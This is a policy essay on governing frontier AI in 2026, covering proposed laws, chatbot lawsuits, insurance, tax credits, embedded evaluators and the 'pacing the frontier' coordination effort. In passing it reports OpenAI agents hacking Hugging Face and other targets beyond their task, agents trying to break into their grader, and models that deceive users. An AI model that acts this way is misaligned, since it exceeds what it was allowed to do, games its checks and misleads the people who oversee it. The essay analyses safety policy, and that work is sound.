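Anthropic wanted Congress to replace this arrangement with a law. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June by its chief executive (Amodei), proposed one modelled partly on how the Federal Aviation Administration approves aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The testers could be a government agency, or private organisations that the government authorised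 and inspected. The government could block a model if the tests revealed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism.

Amodei said that Anthropic had supported disclosure laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because nobody knew exactly what the dangers would look like. He now considered those laws inadequate, and he worried that even the more ambitious measures policymakers had begun to consider were at least a year behind the technology.

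On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It also appears weaker than Amodei's June proposal, under which the government would have authorised private evaluators and could have blocked a model for an unacceptable risk. That proposal did not mention imminence.

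There is a reasonable case for involving a court. In June a company had to withdraw its models without being given a detailed explanation, and a judge could have required the government to produce its evidence. Conner, who does not side with the industry on this question, also wants judicial review. But a court case takes time, and the word "imminent" could exclude a model that makes a disaster more likely but isn't linked to a particular attack. Congress could reduce the delay by letting officials suspend a release for a short, fixed period while a judge considers the evidence.

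The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of this provision "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. The timing of the change could matter as much as the wording. The car-restraint rule of 1977 displaced a voluntary airbag programme but never took effect. Congress could avoid a similar gap by keeping the state laws in force until developers had to comply with the federal one.

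## Lawsuits, insurance and funding conditions

A family or a state can sue an AI developer under existing negligence and consumer protection law, without waiting for a legislature to pass an AI law. The best-known safety suits so far concern chatbots that allegedly harmed teenagers. Character.AI and OpenAI both introduced their main safeguards for minors after families sued them, about three years after launching their products. Insurers and funders could press a developer earlier, because an insurer sets its premium before an accident and a funder can set terms before it pays, but few have done so with frontier developers.

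### Chatbots and young users

Character.AI, a much smaller company than the frontier developers, lets people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued it over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI after he died by suicide following long conversations with ChatGPT.

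| | Character.AI | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | 2022 | November 2022 |
| Teenager's death | February 2024 | April 2025 |
| Family's suit | October 2024 | August 2025 |
| Main safeguard that followed | October 2025: no open-ended chats for under-18s | September 2025: parental controls |
| State suits | January 2026: Kentucky | June 2026: Florida; October 2026: eight more states |
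| Other events | October 2026: bankruptcy | August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens |

Garcia sued eight months after her son's death, and Character.AI took another year to announce its limits on minors. Under-18s could then create only one-off stories and videos, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report. The company had also added pop-ups that directed users to mental health resources. OpenAI introduced parental controls only a month after the Raines sued. That is very little time to build such a feature, so either OpenAI had already started work on the controls or they were easy to build. In both cases, it could probably have offered them sooner.

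The suits may well have prompted these changes, but other pressures were growing too. Senate Democrats began looking into the safety of Character.AI and similar apps in April 2025. In September, Raine's father and Garcia testified at a Senate hearing. California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots in mid-October, about two weeks before Character.AI announced its limits. The company had also hired a new chief executive that year, partly to improve its reputation on safety.

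Illinois and several other states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, so her case may have influenced the company through regulators as well as through the court. Measuring the effect of the suits alone would require comparing Character.AI with companion apps that were not sued, but the companies behind those apps would also have read about Garcia's case.

Character.AI agreed to settle five families' cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026, 15 months after she sued. That month Kentucky sued the company and its founders. The state is seeking $2,000 for each wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). If a court counted one violation for each of 50,000 children, the penalty would be $100 million, at least as much as the company's assets, which are between $50 million and $100 million.

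The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, blaming high costs, possible legal liabilities and dealings with regulators. It spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). A company that cannot pay a large judgment, which economists call *judgment-proof*, is less deterred by the threat of one because it can lose only what it owns.

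Character.AI's limits on minors may not survive a sale. On 14 October, forty attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limits were voluntary and incomplete and that a buyer could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). The states want any sale to address children's safety, age checks and privacy. In November, Oregon's attorney general secured a court-appointed monitor, but the monitor's job is to review the sale of users' chats and personal data (Nguyen, *Keeping Kids Safe*, 2026).

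### The states against OpenAI

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The eight states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, Scripps News reported in *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). They accuse the company of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT, and say the chatbot has given dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others.

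Between the two rounds of suits, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The eight states' examples may all predate that release, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states doubt that the current version is safer. Common Sense Media, a children's online safety group, found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until they did. OpenAI calls its protections "industry-leading" and says no system can be perfect.

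The states also complained about OpenAI's models hacking other companies. An old consumer law let them sue over this new kind of accident fairly quickly, less than three months after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face had less leverage because it had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full log of what the models had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed by September.

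Winning a lawsuit takes much longer than filing one. Forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023, and Meta settled with the states in August 2026. It agreed to change Facebook and Instagram and could pay about $18 billion, including under a separate agreement with Texas, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). If the cases against OpenAI took as long, they would end in 2029. But a defendant starts paying lawyers and answering reporters' questions as soon as it learns of the suit, so part of the penalty comes before any damages.

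Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt measures like those it had accepted, and OpenAI has told the states that it wants policies for the whole industry. A company that has to pay for a safeguard wants its rivals to pay for one too. A suit against one developer can therefore create support for an industry-wide rule, which would help with the collective action problem.

Courts can do less about the disasters that most concern frontier developers, because many victims might not know whose model was involved and the developer might owe far more than it could pay.

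### How a premium brings the cost forward

In the first section's invented example, the developer would not spend $20 million on a safeguard to avoid an expected penalty of $30 million three years away, because at its discount rate of 20% a year, that penalty was equivalent to losing only $17.4 million today.

An insurer can put a higher present value on the same penalty. Suppose it earns 5% a year on the money it sets aside for claims. To cover the expected loss of $30 million in three years, it needs a premium of about $25.9 million now, before adding its own costs and profit. If it waives this premium for a developer with the safeguard, the developer can save about $25.9 million by spending $20 million on it, so it has a reason to act immediately.

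The developer would still prefer to buy neither the safeguard nor insurance, because it estimates that going without insurance costs it $17.4 million, less than the safeguard or the premium. Insurance therefore changes the decision only if someone such as a legislature, a lender or an important customer requires it.

The insurer also has to know whether the developer has the safeguard. Otherwise, it will charge careful and careless companies the same, and the safeguard will not lower the developer's premium. Insurance could even make the developer less careful because the insurer would pay for an accident, a problem called *moral hazard*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how insurers can respond by leaving part of each loss with the customer, inspecting the customer's practices, or refusing to pay if the customer breaks the policy's terms.

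An *exclusion*, a clause that removes a kind of loss from a policy, also affects a company immediately if it needs that cover to do business. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off access to liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Most large oil ports would not let tankers dock without it, so most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian oil. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* uses this example to argue that insurers could restrict AI almost as effectively as a government.

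### What insurers offer for AI

American insurers have so far put more effort into excluding AI than into covering it. More than 60 filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests, according to CSIS. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which means a customer could lose cover because of an accusation alone. AIG obtained permission for an exclusion but has no current plans to apply it.

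Erin Kenneally told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that most companies had not bought AI policies but many had lost cover for AI. Many of those businesses may not have noticed. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem because her company sells insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, but the regulators' approvals support her account.

Some insurers sell AI cover. Munich Re pays when an AI system performs worse than an agreed target, so it must evaluate the system first. Armilla AI covers errors and some regulatory violations for up to $25 million per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Underwriters at Beazley, a British insurer, ask customers how they manage AI before agreeing to cover them. These policies come closest to rewarding safety practices in advance, but most are for businesses that use AI, and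 the coverage limits are far below the claims a frontier developer could face.

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. California's SB 53 treats an incident as catastrophic at $1 billion in damage, more than three times that amount. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and its insurance did not cover the full amount. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to pay. Anthropic also disclosed that insuring its directors and officers had already become more expensive.

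Insurers have two reasons to be cautious about AI. They set premiums using records of past losses, and there are few for AI. The known losses range from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost over its chatbot's bad advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement, so their average is little help in predicting the next claim. Insurers also rely on customers having accidents at different times. If an insurer's 10,000 customers all use the same AI model, one fault could lead to thousands of claims at once.

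Insurance exclusions put most of the pressure on the businesses that use AI, because developers limit what those businesses can recover from them. OpenAI's standard contract caps its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, though it separately protects customers against intellectual property claims. A business that pays $100,000 a year could recover no more than that if a faulty answer cost it $5 million. Even large customers often accept these terms because they have only a few frontier developers to choose from.

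Supporters of AI insurance point to cyber insurance. Cyber insurers send customers long questionnaires about their defences and reduce premiums for those with good defences. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* credits these insurers with improving security at countless companies. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff studied the same market and concluded that insurers competed mainly on price, enforced their requirements inconsistently and may have financed criminals by reimbursing ransom payments. Even CSIS, which wants more AI insurance, accepts much of this criticism. The cyber insurance market also took about 20 years to mature.

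The disagreement is partly about whether insurers can check what their customers do. An insurer that sends out a questionnaire about passwords is at least asking about known defences. An ordinary insurer would know far less about a frontier developer's models than METR's embedded evaluators do, unless it could demand similar access.

Cristian Trout, who wrote *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks governments would have to create the market. He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophes only, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. Joint ownership would give each developer a financial interest in its rivals' safety, as it does for nuclear utilities. He would also stop developers from relying solely on a *captive*, an insurer that a company owns and uses to cover itself. A developer's payment to its own captive stays within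 the group, and no outsider has to judge whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered captives.

Trout now works for AIUC, which would benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though he finished the research before joining. His proposal is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a developer with short horizons will not pay the premium voluntarily. CSIS points out that AI is a harder case than nuclear power, where regulators know the location of every reactor and an accident happens at one plant. A faulty model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and an insurer would have to decide which losses came from the same accident.

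No frontier developer is publicly known to have adopted a safeguard to get insurance. For now, the evidence that premiums can improve safety comes from other industries.

### Tax credits and government purchases

Governments could also reward developers for acting early. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes tax credits for safety research and an advantage for safer companies when the federal government buys AI. Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that such rewards have a better chance in Washington than mandates because they do not require lawmakers to restrict American companies. The work developers do to earn the rewards could also provide the tests and standards that a later law would need.

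Arbel models the research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged drug companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. These companies already had money but preferred to spend it on more profitable drugs. Arbel sees the same problem in AI. OpenAI promised its long-term safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by 2023, but he says the team received only 1% to 2%. OpenAI disbanded the team in less than a year, according to *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a similar proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A credit would lower the cost of safety research for the managers who divide computing power among teams.

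Arbel suggests giving buyers a tax reduction of perhaps 10% on the price of AI services that pass a safety certification. Foreign developers would also want to qualify, as foreign appliance makers did when they redesigned their products to earn American energy-efficiency credits. Companies with the best safety records could get priority for government contracts, faster security clearances and access to public data. He also suggests a presidential medal, since researchers and companies already compete for status.

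The research credit depends on distinguishing safety research from other research, but much research serves both safety and commercial purposes. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Arbel acknowledges the problem and proposes audits. He also thinks a modest subsidy would give companies little reason to disguise ordinary research as safety work, because they already spend so heavily on making models more capable.

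A company can also benefit from a tax credit simply by claiming it for work it would have done anyway. Suppose a developer plans to spend $100 million on safety research and raises that to $120 million because of a 25% credit. The government gives up $30 million in tax to obtain $20 million of extra research. A credit on the increase alone would cost $5 million, but it would do less for companies that already spent heavily on safety research, and the increase would be hard to measure in a fast-growing company.

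A developer would also have to wait for a tax credit, because it spends the money first and benefits when it next owes tax, which may be years away if it is losing money. Congress could fix this by paying the credit in cash. Even if delayed, the credit would be a more dependable reward than avoiding a possible fine, provided that Congress did not repeal it in the meantime.

Certification is harder because nobody has a dependable test for some of the things Arbel wants it to cover, such as whether a model behaves deceptively and whether outsiders can understand its reasoning. He suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. Frequent updates would keep the requirements relevant but make the reward less certain for practices that take years to build.

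Similarly, OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law includes a "procurement gate" that would make safety a condition of selling to the government. A critic argues in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that this gate and the plan's other main requirements depend on steps that the blueprint does not spell out. Officials need an accepted way to identify unsafe models before they can refuse to buy them.

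Customers can also use their purchasing power to weaken a developer's restrictions. Arbel cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War as proof that federal contracts matter even to leading developers. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government was using its position as a customer to seek fewer restrictions, and a future administration could do the same with any procurement scheme that Congress leaves to its discretion.

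### Investors and foundations

Few funders are publicly known to have made safety a condition of giving money to a frontier developer. The clearest case dates from 2017, when the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation and later led Anthropic's policy rewrite, joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that depended on donations. The arrangement gave the foundation a say in how OpenAI was run, but did not commit it to any particular safeguard.

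The attorneys general of Delaware and California gained some leverage over OpenAI in 2025, when it wanted to restructure its business as a more conventional company. They agreed to the change after OpenAI accepted conditions, including a safety committee with the power to halt a release. These conditions came from regulators rather than an investor, but OpenAI had a good reason to accept them quickly because part of the investment that the Japanese company SoftBank had promised depended on the restructuring.

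Investors have shown more interest in how safety affects share prices. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, gave Anthropic 8.0 for governance in a scorecard prepared before its IPO, and thought the prospectus could move that score to anywhere between 5.5 and 8.5. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* asked an analyst what news of models "going rogue" meant for shareholders. A share price can fall today because investors expect a lawsuit in three years, so it is one of the few incentives without a built-in delay. But investors also reward fast growth, and they can sell their shares before a rare disaster happens.

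A foundation that offered a leading AI developer $30 million in return for a board seat, as Open Philanthropy did with OpenAI in 2017, would probably be refused now. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November 2026, and the market valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The sale was worth 2,700 times as much as Open Philanthropy's grant.

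Whether a grant can change a particular practice depends more on what the practice costs than on the value of the company. A foundation could easily pay for a $2 million study of whether a model helps novices make a weapon, and that might be enough if the developer had left the study out because of its price. But price is rarely the obstacle for a rich developer, which is more likely to worry that the study will delay a release or reveal something to competitors. A developer with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day, so a $30 million grant would cover little more than a day of lost sales.

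The same $30 million could support an independent testing organisation for years. METR's reviews led Anthropic to revise its risk reports within weeks, although METR could not offer the company money. Foundations probably have more influence when they fund independent testers than when they try to buy a promise from a developer, as long as the developer gives the testers access.

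## The 2026 attempt to slow down together

Lawsuits and funding have mostly affected safeguards on products that developers were already selling. Getting a developer to delay its next model is harder, because a company that waits alone may lose customers, investors and staff to rivals that don't. In the second half of 2026, employees and then executives of the leading developers proposed that everyone slow down together. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each taken some costly steps alone, but no developers had announced a shared binding limit.

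### The employees' request

In July, a total of 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, after which models could improve faster than anyone could understand or control them. Every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the means to slow everyone at once. The signatories asked the American government to back international work on the technical methods and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require.

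The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown, and proposed no speed, date or threshold. That probably made the statement easier to sign. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, added that he wanted developers to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

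Employees have some power over developers because skilled researchers are scarce. Amodei has described asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he wrote, the other companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. If he is right, this pressure can affect a developer within one hiring season, far sooner than a fine would. But Amodei benefits if people believe this account, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic. The July signatories did not threaten to leave if their employers ignored them.

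### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should slow down now for two reasons. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents hacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

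Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time. Today's models deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believes that an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk. He uses "pacing" to mean that companies should take enough time to make each model safe and let outsiders confirm that they have, not that they should halt training.

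| Step | Who has to agree |
|---|---|
| *Embedded evaluators*, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's | Each company can do it alone; Anthropic committed to it in the essay |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support for the parts that raise legal problems |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible | The United States, its allies and China |

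Support came within hours. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed the idea, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. These endorsements required nothing of the executives and did not bind their companies. Musk had signed the best-known call for a pause in March 2023 and launched xAI that July. Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had also supported the option of a pause, on condition that others stopped too. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators was more significant because it did not depend on anyone else.

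An antitrust suit followed on 18 September, six days after the essay. The Trump administration dismissed the request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt by established companies to keep competitors out.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump met the companies' executives and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred term for AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies also agreed to work with independent auditors to check whether their AI systems behave as intended, and to try to stop those systems from hacking into others, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI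 CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The accord is voluntary and does not limit how fast anyone may develop AI, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the same day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

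The accord, like the pledges the Biden White House obtained in 2023, has no penalty for breaking it. It may still have made admitting outside evaluators easier for companies, since a developer that does so is now following the president's stated policy. The accord also mentions future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for stricter rules.

### Two proposals on 30 November

Amodei and OpenAI both published more detailed ideas on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a five-part federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

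Developers would have to assess a model's risks when they begin training it or using it internally, not just when they release it. Government or licensed private testers could block a release or stop internal training. Developers would also have to accept embedded evaluators. After finishing a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait (60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal) before using it to help build the next one. Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set levels of ability unless their safety and security had improved to match.

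This is much stricter than Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would also have overridden some state laws. Amodei later wrote that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, with states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" so that people would keep control over their own future. Developers would agree on a series of limits and pass each one only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, as Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

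Such limits require a measure of ability. A week earlier, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of its training. A perplexity of four means the model's predictions of the next piece of text are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely options, so lower is better. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss.

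OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated for METR that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February. Suppose developers agreed to stop when their loss was 0.1 lower than today's best. At the old rate, they would have about four and a half years before reaching that limit to finish the safeguards needed to pass it, but at the new rate they would have under eight months.

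On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with his company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but identified three problems with using it as a limit. Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, because it does not depend on *reinforcement learning*, the later stage in which a model learns to write code or solve science problems through trial and error. Developers could easily game the measure. A limit on pretraining would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which it would not restrict.

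The last problem may be the most serious. A developer that reached the agreed loss could technically comply with the limit while making the same base model far better at hacking or AI research. Pachocki had allowed for "other measurements" alongside loss, so the two companies do not necessarily disagree about the principle, but they have yet to agree on a number.

Pachocki acknowledged that competitors would learn more about OpenAI's position from these figures, but he thought the need for shared measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Within two weeks, Kaplan released the curve for Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, and wrote that he was "responding in kind," though sharing these figures was a small step.

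### What the companies did

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six people from METR were working inside the company. OpenAI made agreements with four organisations in November and described the agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October, 33 days after Amodei promised it | Mid-November |
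| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Control over what they publish | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

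Amodei and Anthropic both compare the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound somewhat stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal powers and a bank cannot ask them to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal, as they did in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

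The evaluators shorten the wait before anyone notices a breach. An outsider who reads a risk report in August may learn about a fault from the previous year, while an evaluator on site could find it in days. The evaluators cannot impose a penalty, but they can report findings that the public might otherwise never hear about.

Anthropic took further steps in November. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research into making future models more capable, though safety and security teams can. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It also began moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards,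 on top of dozens who had already moved.

These are changes in conduct, and the staff transfers and the delay are substantial sacrifices. But Amodei calls the steps experiments, not permanent commitments. The company can reverse them at any time, and in February it had already withdrawn a stronger promise to pause.

The 14-day wait is also far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants in law. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He assumed that AI might need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous levels. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because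 researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

OpenAI had already taken its most expensive step by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported this on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI did not need a matching promise from any rival first. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it gave up one model and perhaps a month or two of sales.

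It is hard to credit the call for a slowdown with this decision, because OpenAI had several other reasons to be more careful that autumn. It faced lawsuits and questions from Europe about the Hugging Face attack, and a model that deceives its users is a poor product. The day after the report, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

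By early December, the companies had exchanged data and let evaluators in, and two had separately delayed models. They had not announced a shared limit on training, a common threshold for stopping, or a penalty for a company that went ahead. Congress had not passed any of Amodei's five principles. The United States and China had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents but had not agreed to limit development.

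### Is an antitrust exemption necessary?

American antitrust law prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are especially hostile to agreements between competitors to produce less, and an agreement to hold back better models looks much like one. Anyone who loses money because of an illegal agreement can sue for three times the amount lost.

Good intentions are not much of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered American engineers' rule against competing with one another on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and said such arguments belonged in Congress. Developers who told a judge that competition makes AI unsafe would be making a similar argument.

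Antitrust regulators have good reason to be suspicious when companies discuss how slowly to develop a technology, because the companies may slow down the safety work too. In 1969 the federal government accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to delay devices that reduced smog. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

But much of the present effort needs no exemption. A company can decide on its own to admit evaluators, postpone training or shelve a model. Companies can share warnings about dangerous faults, as members of the Frontier Model Forum already do, with little legal risk if they leave out prices and product plans. They can also lobby together for a law and all obey it once Congress passes it. Amodei wrote only that "some forms" of coordination were legally challenging.

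The legal difficulty is greatest for a direct agreement between rivals not to train beyond a certain point. Pachocki tried to reduce it by suggesting that companies adopt common limits individually. Companies that merely copy one another's public policies have not necessarily made an agreement. But if each announced that it would stop as soon as the others did, a court might treat the announcements as an offer and acceptances. A conditional commitment therefore carries more legal risk than a promise to stop regardless of what the others do.

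The government could remove much of this risk without a new law. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, though this would not stop private suits. Presidents have also used the 1950 Defense Production Act to sponsor agreements between competitors and protect them from antitrust claims, as the first Trump administration did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. The current administration has called an exemption "moat-digging", so companies that want a binding joint limit will probably have to persuade Congress.

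### Chinese developers

If American developers slow down, Chinese developers, who have not promised to stop, may catch up. Amodei accepts that this limits how much the United States can slow down on its own. He estimates that the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months.

On those figures, American developers would keep most of their lead after a short delay. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead and an eighth of a twelve-month one. Chinese developers also learn from American models, so they would probably slow down somewhat if the leaders did. And Anthropic is using part of its delay to protect its model weights, because their theft would help China more than a six-week delay would.

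The argument weakens if the delays continue, because four such delays would use up nearly all of a six-month lead. Amodei proposes extending the lead by tightening controls on exports of advanced chips, and he supports three bills in Congress to do so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that America has room for reasonable precautions.

Export controls may also make China less willing to cooperate, since its government would be negotiating a slowdown with a country that was trying to hold it back. But a China with fewer chips would have more to gain from a deal, and its government has its own reasons to fear models that escape control. The proposed hotline would at least let the two sides practise cooperating on something small, and they could use it without trusting each other's accounts of their training runs.

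### Investors

Anthropic went public in November, so it now has many shareholders who expect it to grow. Its prospectus reportedly described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A chief executive who gives up growth for safety risks angering those shareholders.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on 30 November after Amodei announced the delays. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may have thought the steps too small to matter. Some may also have hoped that a federal law would burden competitors. But the rise makes it harder to argue that investors will automatically punish any restraint.

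The timing of the costs helps explain it. Anthropic can keep selling its existing models while it postpones training, and will lose sales only when its next model arrives late, probably well into 2027. Companies give less weight to a loss that comes later, whether it is a fine or lost sales, so a pause seems cheap at first. Investors may become less patient once a rival is selling a better model than Anthropic's.

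Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. This protects them in court, but shareholders can still sell their shares. Altman said in September that OpenAI would postpone its own public share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions." OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, from private investors, who will also want growth.

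### Checking that rivals comply

A developer will hold back only if it can find out whether its competitors are doing the same. Amodei mainly proposes to check this with evaluators inside each company, and they should work well for some promises. A company records which employees use which models, so an evaluator with access to those records could see whether researchers had used a new model in its first 14 days.

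The evaluator would also have to decide what the developer had used the model for. Anthropic's wait covers research into more capable models but not safety research, and a single project often serves both. A simpler rule, such as no internal use for 14 days, would be easier to check but would also delay the safety work that the wait is supposed to allow.

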